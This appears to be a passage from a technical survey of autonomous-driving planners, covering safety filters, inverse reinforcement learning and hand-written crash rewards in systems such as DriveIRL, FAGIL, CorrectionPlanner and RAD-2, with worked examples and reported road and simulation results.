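Suppose a car circles at 8 m/s on a ring with a radius of 15 metres. A forecast that extends its velocity in a straight line places it off the ring, about 8 metres from its real position after two seconds. The filter could then approve an entry into a space that the circling car is about to occupy. Speed changes cause errors too. A car that enters at 5 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 14 metres in two seconds instead of the predicted 10.

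Hard braking is also not always safe, even though the filter always permits it. If the policy responds to a conflict too late, the car brakes but still hits the other vehicle, and it can't swerve because the simulator fixes its path. A car that stops in the ring may also block others.

A filter that checks only the manoeuvre itself can also approve one that leads to a crash afterwards. For example, a car can accelerate for two seconds without touching anything but end up so close to the car ahead, and at such a speed, that braking cannot prevent a collision.

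### DriveIRL: check the candidates, then rank them

DriveIRL, from the driverless-car company Motional, checks the time after the manoeuvre as well as the manoeuvre itself. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense urban traffic using IRL.

At each planning step, a hand-written program generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, with accelerations from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to 1.5 m/s². The filter removes the unsafe candidates. A network trained by IRL scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

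To check a candidate, the filter has the car follow it for one second and then brake at 2.5 m/s². It assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres.

Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s and are 22 metres apart. The leader stops after 14.3 metres. If our car holds its speed for a second and then brakes, it needs 30 metres to stop, so the gap shrinks by 15.7 metres to 6.3 and the candidate passes. If it first accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it needs 37.2 metres. The gap would shrink to −0.9 metres, which means a collision, so the filter rejects the candidate. (The real filter also limits how quickly the brakes take hold, which adds a few metres.)

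SHAIL's forecast assumes constant velocity, so driving at 10 m/s behind a car that is also travelling at 10 m/s would count as safe at any distance. DriveIRL's rule instead requires a gap that leaves time to stop. Phan-Minh and colleagues call this rule a kind of recursive guarantee, because a car that has followed a safe candidate for one second can still brake safely.

### A reward learned from the options a driver turned down

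DriveIRL uses the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, with the network's score as a trajectory's reward. It compares the human's choice only with the candidate trajectories for that scene, so the normalising sum Z has at most about 150 terms. Training can therefore compute Z directly, without the slow inner loop of earlier maximum entropy methods.

The score depends on features such as the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the maximum jerk and the speed limit. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the scoring model on part of a set of 182,032 Las Vegas driving scenes, each 11 seconds long (about 556 hours in total). They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well.

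This training provides the reward with information about danger without requiring any crashes. When the recorded driver slows behind a queue, the candidate list also contains trajectories that accelerate into it. Training lowers their scores because the driver chose something else. An AIRL discriminator gets such examples only if the learner drives into the queue.

As with the other learned rewards, however, the data don't determine how bad a collision is. Once a candidate scores 5 points below the chosen one, it is less than 1% as likely, and further training does little to lower its score, whether it ends in an uncomfortable stop or a fatal collision. The filter distinguishes between these outcomes separately from the learned score.

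Two of Phan-Minh and colleagues' experiments show how much the reward depends on the designer's choices. In 1,000 simulated scenes without the filter, the car hit a vehicle in front of it in 0.1% of cases. Removing the time-to-collision feature raised the rate to 5.5%. The second experiment changed which candidates could serve as training targets. No candidate matches the human's trajectory exactly, so in training the program treats the closest one as the correct answer. That candidate is sometimes unsafe, for example because it stops a little later than the human did and clips the car ahead. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left such candidates in, the collision rate rose to 3.6%.

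### Small effects in simulation, larger ones on the road

In the main test, each planner drove for ten seconds in each of 3,000 new scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Phan-Minh and colleagues counted only collisions with vehicles in front, because a car following its recording can hit the planner's slower car from behind through no fault of the planner. They defined tailgating as coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

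| Planner | Front collisions | Tailgating | Comfort score | Distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with the filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without the filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.992 | 3.96 |

The difference in collisions is about three scenes against nine, which could be chance. The drop in tailgating is more convincing. The filter also brought the car slightly closer to the human's path, whereas SHAIL's manoeuvres made the driving less human-like.

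Phan-Minh and colleagues then drove on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of its behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in areas where the rules of the test required it. Because the drives were so short, the difference in interventions is only weak evidence that the filter helped.

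Motional later repeated the comparison over much longer distances. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) retrained DriveIRL on 1,360 hours of driving and tested it with and without its filter. In 134 simulated scenes where another car cut in abruptly, the filter reduced collisions from 34% to 16%. The next table gives the average number of miles between events on public roads in Las Vegas. The last column is for TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues' new planner.

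| Event | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with the filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total miles driven | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeover, any cause | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| – vehicle ahead | 2.57 | 87.9 | none |
| – car cutting in | 5.36 | 43.95 | none |
| – traffic light | 8.04 | 12.56 | 67.10 |
| Driving too slowly | 5.85 | 2.84 | 134.2 |
| Discomfort | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |

The filter reduced safety takeovers by a factor of almost five. The rates imply that operators took over because of a vehicle ahead 25 times without the filter and once with it. Traffic lights caused eight takeovers without the filter and seven of the 13 that remained with it, because the filter checks only for collisions and does not stop the car from driving through a red light.

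Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation and confirmed that a substantial number were not needed to avoid a collision. Takeovers therefore measure how unsafe the driving felt to a professional driver, which matters to passengers, but they do not measure the collision rate.

### When the filter leaves too little to choose from

With the filter, the car drove too slowly about twice as often and was uncomfortable more often. Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the candidate trajectories. DriveIRL generates much the same range of accelerations in every scene, and most candidates brake or accelerate too hard for the situation. Once the filter has removed the dangerous ones, there may be no comfortable option, such as a gentle stop, left to select with the learned reward, and sometimes no candidates remain.

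Suppose a car cuts in and the right response is to brake at 2.2 m/s². If the generator produces only 2 and 3.5 m/s² as options and the filter rejects 2, the car brakes at 3.5. This fits what Tomov and colleagues saw in individual cut-ins, where the unfiltered car braked too little and the filtered car braked too sharply. In their most detailed simulator, the filter reduced front collisions from 5% to 3% of runs, but collisions in which replayed cars hit the car from behind rose from 16% to 28%. Real drivers would usually have braked, so Tomov and colleagues read these rear collisions as a sign of slow driving.

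TreeIRL keeps the learned scoring but generates the candidates by Monte Carlo tree search. The search tests sequences of acceleration changes against a traffic forecast and spends more time on those that score well on a hand-written reward for safety, comfort and speed. It then passes up to 100 promising trajectories to the IRL network, which picks the most human-like. In the cut-in test, TreeIRL collided slightly more often than the filtered DriveIRL (19% against 16%) but had a higher comfort score (0.87 against 0.75).

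On the road, TreeIRL did better on every measure in the table. It also used a different program to smooth its planned trajectories, and Motional trained its scoring network slightly differently, so not all of the improvement comes from the search. Still, the results fit the diagnosis, because better candidates gave the car ways to avoid a collision without stopping abruptly.

### Planning for the worst that other drivers can do

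SHAIL's filter assumes that other cars keep their velocity, and DriveIRL's assumes that they brake. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) assumes only limits on how fast other drivers can accelerate and turn. Its method, FAGIL, treats an action as safe only if the car could follow it with a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do within those limits. The fallback manoeuvres are an emergency brake and simple swerves.

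Let d be minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge, so that d is above zero only after a collision. The worst-case cost of action a in state s is then

w(s,a) = min over own manoeuvres, max over others' behaviour, max over time of d.

The action is safe if w ≤ 0. If a neighbouring car is 1 metre from the lane marking and can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it could reach the marking within one second. The check must treat part of the lane as occupied from then on, even if the car shows no sign of moving over.

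Acceleration is continuous, so a program can't check every value. Geiger and Straehle divide the possible actions into boxes and use a few checks to judge each whole box. Suppose braking at 1 m/s² leaves 3 metres to spare in the worst case, and changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² alters this margin by at most 4 metres. Then every action within 0.75 m/s² of that one is also safe. A second version of FAGIL checks only the corners of each box. This is enough if the worst-case cost is a convex function of the action, because such a function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Geiger and Straehle concede that their driving experiment met this condition only roughly.

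The safety layer keeps an action that lies in a safe box and moves any other action to the corresponding place in the nearest safe box. For example, suppose acceleration is divided into four boxes: −4 to −2, −2 to 0, 0 to 2 and 2 to 4 m/s². Their probabilities under the policy are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the upper two are unsafe. An intended acceleration of 0.5 m/s² becomes braking at 1.5 m/s². All the probability of the unsafe boxes moves into the box from −2 to 0, so the car brakes gently with probability 0.9 and hard with probability 0.1. SHAIL would instead remove the unsafe probability and rescale the rest, giving 0.75 for gentle braking and 0.25 for hard braking.

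The training algorithm needs a probability density for each action, and shifting the boxes keeps this density easy to compute. At −1.5 m/s², it is the sum of the original densities at −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the three intended actions that are mapped to −1.5. Replacing every unsafe action with the nearest safe one would be simpler, but in this example every unsafe action would become exactly 0. That single point would have a probability of 0.6 and therefore no density.

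If no box is entirely safe, the car carries out the fallback manoeuvre it stored at the previous step. A car that starts with a safe action therefore always has a safe action available, as long as the other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

### Train with the filter, or add it afterwards?

Geiger and Straehle argue against training an ordinary GAIL policy and switching on the safety layer only when the car drives, because the layer can take the car into situations that were absent from training. This approach does require much less computation than training with the layer on.

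In their example, a car follows another at a constant distance. The learned policy occasionally lets the car drift too close, but it has also learned to drop back. Once the designer adds the filter, the car can't get that close, and the only safe action left takes it onto the side strip. The policy never drove there in training, so it hasn't learned how to return, and the car stays there for good.

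Suppose the drift occurs with probability 0.001 per step. The filtered car then spends an average of about 5 steps on the side strip in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive. The average almost quadruples because an early mistake affects more steps in a longer drive. For a policy that recovers within two steps, the average would only double, from 0.2 to 0.4.

Geiger and Straehle prove a general version. Let T be the number of steps, ε the distance between the imitator's and the expert's distributions over states and actions, and c the largest cost of a single step. If the policy trains with the safety layer, its total cost differs from the expert's by at most 2εTc. If the designer adds the layer only after training, the difference can grow in proportion to εT² until the whole drive has gone wrong.

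The second result is a worst case. Its proof constructs a situation from which the car cannot recover, but on most roads a car on the side strip can rejoin the traffic. The comparison also assumes that both policies reach the same ε in training. This may unfairly favour training with the layer, because the layer changes actions abruptly and, as Geiger and Straehle acknowledge, can make adversarial training less stable.

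The tests used about 1,500 car trajectories from the HighD recordings. RAIL, the version of GAIL with fixed penalties, was another baseline. Each method was tested with two kinds of policy: a normal distribution over actions and a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. Final error is the distance from the real car after four seconds.

| Method | Crash or off-road, normal | Final error, normal | Crash or off-road, flexible | Final error, flexible |
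|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 13% | 1.32 m | 11% | 1.22 m |
| RAIL | 22% | 1.35 m | 11% | 1.50 m |
| GAIL, layer added afterwards | 0% | 1.78 m | 0% | 1.72 m |
| FAGIL, corner check | 0% | 1.70 m | 0% | 1.69 m |
| FAGIL, margin check | 0% | 1.77 m | 0% | 1.68 m |

The layer prevented every collision, whether or not the policy had trained with it, but it also left the cars roughly 40 centimetres further from the real ones. RAIL's collision penalties did not help here, which Geiger and Straehle think may be due to the small data set.

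The zeros depend on favourable conditions. Geiger and Straehle removed scenes that were unsafe from the start, and they deleted other vehicles once those vehicles were behind the controlled car. Without the second step, almost any action could count as unsafe, because a driver behind might deliberately crash into the car. They also warn that planning for the worst case can make a car too cautious, and that the boxes become too numerous to check when an action has more than a few dimensions.

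Training with the layer reduced the final error by at most 8 centimetres, which Geiger and Straehle call a rather narrow gap. They argue that the effect grows with the length of the drive, so four seconds may be too short to show it.

The difference was larger in a test with simulated drones in narrow mazes, but it did not always favour the same method. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), policies trained with a safety layer on the smallest data set reached the goal 102 times, compared with 60 when the layer was added after training. In one bend, the layer added afterwards brought the drone to a standstill, much like the car on the side strip, while the policy trained with the layer kept enough forward acceleration to get through. With larger training budgets, however, adding the layer afterwards worked better, possibly because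 a well-trained policy rarely triggers the layer and so gains little from training with it.

The *CBF-RL* experiment showed that a policy trained with a filter can be unsafe without it. In the example with four boxes, a policy that outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and one that outputs braking at 1.5 m/s² produce the same driving and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the second. SHAIL has the same problem, because when its filter sets the probability of accelerating to zero, the learned preference for accelerating no longer affects what the car does, so training does not change it.

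*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on the filter's corrections. It alternates ordinary imitation steps with blocks of safety steps. In a safety step, the filter computes the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposes, and the policy learns to propose that action instead. For example, if the policy proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s² and the filter permits nothing above −1 m/s², the policy is trained towards −1 m/s². Because the two kinds of step are separate, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight between imitation and safety in a single loss. The method trains on a fixed set of recorded states, and its main test is simulated car racing. Since the safety steps cover only recorded states, the policy may still need the filter when it drifts away from them.

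## Three 2026 systems that write the safety reward by hand

Careful driving is consistent with both a small and a large crash penalty, so IRL can't determine how bad a crash is. A designer can instead set the collision penalty by hand and train the policy on it with reinforcement learning. Augmented AIRL and RAIL combined hand-set penalties with a learned reward. Three systems from 2026 drop the learned reward and use recorded driving mainly to keep the car's behaviour human-like.

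Researchers have often written driving rewards badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and found that 13 rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of rewarding good outcomes. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes and letting the learner work out how to achieve them. They also suggest calculating how much risk a car following a given reward would take and comparing that with the risk people find acceptable.

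### Self-play with a reward of plus or minus one

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) uses the simplest of the three rewards. A car gets +1 for coming within 2 metres of its goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no terms for comfort, following distance or traffic rules.

The policy trains by self-play, with copies of it driving all the vehicles in a scene. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The simulator places each vehicle at its recorded starting point and gives it its last recorded position as a goal. Training covers 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

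This reward fails the risk check. Arriving is worth 1, standing still 0 and crashing −1, so without discounting the reward favours driving over standing still whenever the risk of a crash is below 50%. Discounting also favours arriving sooner. At the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. If a crash would end the drive halfway, a reward-maximising policy would accept a crash risk of up to about 10% to arrive at step 38 instead of step 64. The trained cars crash far less often than this, presumably because most scenes have a fast route that is also safe.

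Self-play can also produce driving conventions that human drivers don't share. Two copies of a policy might learn to cross a junction at full speed a metre apart, which works only if both drivers know the convention. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reported robust, natural-looking driving after 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human data. But *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using such policies on real roads. One response is to add terms to the reward. *TerraTransfer* (2026) adds terms for comfort, lane centring and traffic rules, among others, and varies their weights at random from car to car.

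### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues keep the reward minimal and add human data instead. They train a network by behaviour cloning on 200 recordings, about 30 minutes in total, of people manually driving Waymo's vehicles. This network, called the anchor, then stays fixed. While the self-play policy trains, its loss includes the penalty

λ · KL(π_H(·|o) ‖ π(·|o)), with λ = 0.075,

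where π_H is the anchor, π is the policy being trained and o is what the car observes. The penalty is an average over the situations that the policy reaches in simulation, so it also applies where the policy has left the recorded ones.

With the penalty, the policy follows the human data when the reward is neutral, and the reward has more influence as the danger grows. Suppose the anchor makes a close lane change 30% of the time. If changing lane and staying have the same expected reward, the policy also changes lane 30% of the time. If the lane change adds 5 percentage points of crash risk, its expected reward is 0.1 lower, because a crash turns +1 into −1, and the policy's rate falls to about 14%. With 50 points of added risk, it falls to about 2%. These figures ignore any rescaling of the reward during training.

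The order of the two distributions in the KL term also matters for safety. Suppose the anchor never swerves in an emergency, because no recorded driver had to, and the policy swerves half the time. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is about 0.05. With the order reversed, the penalty would be infinite. The policy can therefore learn emergency manoeuvres that are missing from the recordings, as long as it still assigns the human actions a reasonable probability.

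On its own, the anchor reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The policy trained with it does far better, but Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how reinforcement learning corrects the anchor's mistakes, or how much the result depends on the anchor's quality.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out much of the recorded data. The road layouts, starting points and goals came from 50,000 recorded scenes totalling about 125 hours. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten scenes, the policy caused collisions in 14% of its test drives, compared with 0.7% with 50,000 scenes.

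### Fewer and gentler collisions

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes. Each policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the fault of the policy's car if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

They measured severity by Δv, the change in the car's velocity at impact, which is a good predictor of injury. For two vehicles,

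Δv = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · 1.1 · closing speed,

where m₁ is the mass of the car and m₂ that of the other vehicle. If two equally heavy cars approach each other at 10 m/s, each has a Δv of 5.5 m/s. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above 15 mph, or 6.7 m/s.

| Measure | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 213 (2.1%) | 62 (0.6%) |
| Share of these above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
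| Highest Δv | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Drives that left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Position error along the direction of travel | 13.33 m | 5.56 m |
| Sideways position error | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by about 70%. If the severity shares apply to all the collisions counted, about 50 were above 15 mph without human data and about one with it. The published average Δv also fell, from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, but the 2.10 figure can't be right, because the paper's shares of collisions above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply an average of at least 2.56 m/s without human data. The human data therefore probably reduced severity by more than the published averages suggest.

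The position errors suggest that speed is a main cause. Without human data, the cars roughly followed the human's path but got far ahead of the human. Their drives lasted 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularised policy. A slower car has more time to react and hits less hard. In the study's videos, the regularised cars also keep longer gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections, although the reward has no terms for these behaviours.

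However, the regularised cars left the road more than twice as often. The reward penalises leaving the road as heavily as a collision, and by that measure the increase offsets more than half of the reduction in at-fault collisions.

### The most realistic model crashed more

Cornelisse and colleagues also compared their policy with a version of SMART, an imitation model that predicts each vehicle's next short movement. This version was trained on the whole Waymo training set, about 52 days of driving, and then fine-tuned in simulation. It had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% for the regularised self-play policies. The realism score averages how closely speeds, accelerations, distances to other objects and similar quantities match human driving, so a rare crash barely changes it, just as it barely changes the divergence that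 GAIL minimises.

The self-play policy's lead disappeared in harder traffic. In the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths, the policy with 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.6% of drives and SMART in 2.7%. These figures contradict the paper's text, which states that the lead holds by the same margins. The self-play policy without human data caused collisions in 4.9% of drives. Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable, because the recorded vehicles don't react and sometimes cut in abruptly.

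It is also unclear how much self-play contributed. A policy trained directly among recorded vehicles caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, fewer than any of the self-play policies. It did worse, at 0.8% to 1.2%, when copies of it drove all the cars. *DriveZero* (2026), which compared self-play with training one car among other traffic, found no consistent advantage for self-play.

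### CorrectionPlanner: proposing a motion and taking it back

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, published in March, start with an imitation policy and then train it with a reward for the whole drive:

r = progress if there is no collision, and −1 if there is one.

Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver, capped at 1. The reward uses only these two terms because a planner can easily avoid collisions by barely moving. But a planner can still earn a high reward while taking a lot of risk. A safe drive with 94% progress earns 0.94, the same expected reward as full progress with a 3% risk of a crash. The planner's measured collision rate is about 2%, so this trade-off is close to how it actually drives.

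The policy drives by choosing among 1,024 short movements, each lasting half a second. A separate network, the collision critic, estimates whether the proposed movement will lead to a collision within the next five steps, or 2.5 seconds. If the critic's score exceeds 0.75, the planner adds the movement to a list of rejected movements, and the policy proposes another one with this list as an extra input. The planner repeats this up to five times per step, then executes the last proposal.

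Suppose the policy proposes turning left at 8 m/s in front of an oncoming car. The critic rejects the proposal, and the policy takes the rejected turn as an input and may propose 5 m/s instead. If the critic rejects that too, the policy takes both rejected proposals as inputs to the next one. Unlike S-AIRL's safety critic, which changed the recovered reward, this critic changes only what the car does.

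The critic learns from simulated drives, including many that end in a crash. Another imitation model controls the surrounding traffic, so the other vehicles react to the planner. During this training, a penalty of 0.1 · KL(π_imitation ‖ π) discourages the policy from departing from the imitation policy. The KL term has the same form as in the self-play study, but here the reference policy already drives competently. The extra training concentrates on about 100,000 drives selected for possible collisions, and the penalty should help preserve ordinary driving.

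Guo and colleagues tested the planner in Waymo scenes with simulated traffic that reacts to the car:

| Version | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34% | 95.77% |
| Imitation with correction | 2.31% | 95.41% |
| Reinforcement learning without correction | 2.21% | 94.98% |
| Reinforcement learning, redrawing rejected movements | 2.09% | 94.18% |
| CorrectionPlanner | 1.68% | 94.23% |

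The full system had 28% fewer collisions than imitation alone. Without correction, the crash penalty lowered the collision rate only from 2.34% to 2.21%. Correction had little effect until the policy had learned to use it. Redrawing from the same distribution didn't help much, because the new movement was usually similar to the rejected one. SECURE had the same problem and solved it by widening the distribution.

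On nuPlan, a separate set of recordings, the collision rate fell from 2.63% with imitation alone to 2.04%. When the Waymo vehicles repeated their recorded movements instead of reacting, CorrectionPlanner's rate was 2.43%, compared with 3.02% for the best other planner.

The results depend heavily on the critic's threshold. The table gives figures for up to five corrections per step. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of collisions that the critic predicted.

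| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Warning time | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.50% |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.23% |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.31 | about 1 s | 2.00% | 94.68% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 reduced progress by almost 17 percentage points, because about four in five warnings were then false. The critic's score isn't a true probability, since Guo and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, although collisions are rare. A designer would therefore have to set the threshold by testing, and might have to reset it for other traffic. The threshold also sets the balance between safety and progress, even though it isn't part of the reward.

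### RAD-2: a discriminator that scores outcomes

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) uses a generator and a discriminator. The generator, trained by imitation on about 50,000 hours of driving, proposes 32 trajectories. The discriminator scores each from 0 to 1, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. This discriminator learns from what happens to the car in simulation, whereas GAIL's scores how human the driving looks. DriveIRL also ranks candidate trajectories, but it learned its ranking from what human drivers chose.

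The safety reward for a drive depends on its most dangerous moment:

r_coll = min over t of (T_t − T_max),

where T_t is the time until the car would hit something on its projected path, capped at T_max. With a T_max of 3 seconds, for example, a drive that comes within 1 second of a collision earns −2, and a drive that is never within 3 seconds of one earns 0. This reward penalises near misses, which the rewards of the other two systems ignore.

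The efficiency reward is highest when the car covers 5% to 10% more distance than the human driver did, and falls outside that range. Covering 95% or 120% of the human's distance lowers the reward by 0.1. This term prescribes a pace instead of rewarding an outcome, which Knox and colleagues warn against. It also depends on a recording of how far a person drove in the same scene.

To train the discriminator, the simulator runs several drives from the same starting point and compares their rewards in groups of four. If the safety rewards are −3, −2, −1 and 0, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then raises the scores of the trajectories chosen in the better drives and lowers the scores of those chosen in the worse ones. The car keeps to each chosen trajectory for eight steps, which makes it easier to tell which choice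 led to the outcome.

The training program also improves the generator. If one of the generator's trajectories comes too close to a collision, the program keeps the path but shortens the distance travelled along it, and the generator learns to produce the slower version. If the car is lagging and the road is clear, the program lengthens the distance instead.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on 512 short scenes with a high risk of collision and another 512 used to measure efficiency. The last column gives the share of efficiency scenes in which the car covered at least the reference distance.

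| Training | Collision rate | Full distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Generator adjusted | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Generator adjusted, with further imitation | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| Discriminator trained | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| Full RAD-2 | 23.4% | 73.6% |

RAD-2 had 56% fewer collisions than imitation alone, and an at-fault rate of 9.2% compared with 26.4%. The rates are high because Gao and colleagues selected scenes where the imitation-trained generator got into danger, which also puts that baseline at a disadvantage. But on a separate set of 256 photorealistic scenes, RAD-2 still had a collision rate of 25.0%, compared with 50.9% for the same baseline. The best competing system had a rate of 26.9%, a difference of only about five scenes. Gao and colleagues also report that passengers perceived the driving as safer on real roads, but give no figures.

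In the third row of the table, further imitation of human data restored the car's efficiency but raised the collision rate from 28.7% to 40.3%, losing almost half of the safety gain. Human data made the driving safer in the self-play study because the cars had been rushing, whereas RAD-2's adjusted generator had already learned to slow down, and imitation partly reversed that.

### Naming the crash and leaving the rest to the data

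A hand-written collision penalty has an advantage over a learned one because it stays the same after the policy stops crashing, and an engineer can read and change it. Designers already know that collisions are bad, so they have little reason to infer this from human drivers, who almost never collide.

Most of driving isn't about collisions, though. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) repeats the usual argument for IRL, that a driving reward is hard to write. The three systems don't refute this argument, because they specify only the easy part by hand and take much of the rest from people, through an anchor, an imitation policy or a comparison with a recorded drive.

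None of the three rewards penalises running a red light when nobody is coming. Human data could discourage it, but only if the policy can detect the light. The self-play policy's inputs describe the car, nearby road users and pieces of road, but not traffic lights. To teach this policy to stop at red lights, its designers would need to add an input for the lights, and either a new reward term or enough human examples of stopping.

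The human data in these systems also can't show why people drive as they do. An anchor may show that drivers wait at a certain junction 80% of the time, but not whether they wait out of caution, courtesy or respect for the law. The reason matters when conditions change. If the junction gets a wider view of oncoming traffic, cautious drivers should wait less often, while law-abiding ones should wait as often as before.

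*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Ng and Russell's two reasons for inferring rewards: to model how humans and animals behave, and to build agents that perform well. The three systems with hand-written safety rewards compete with IRL only on the second. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) is an example of the first. It used maximum entropy IRL to infer the preferences of pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other. The study fitted the reward weights ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers, and then used the weights to rank that pair's real choices among the alternatives. On a scale where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance, the choices averaged 0.898. The weights therefore describe preferences that other drivers share, but the test did not measure how safely a vehicle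 would drive with them.
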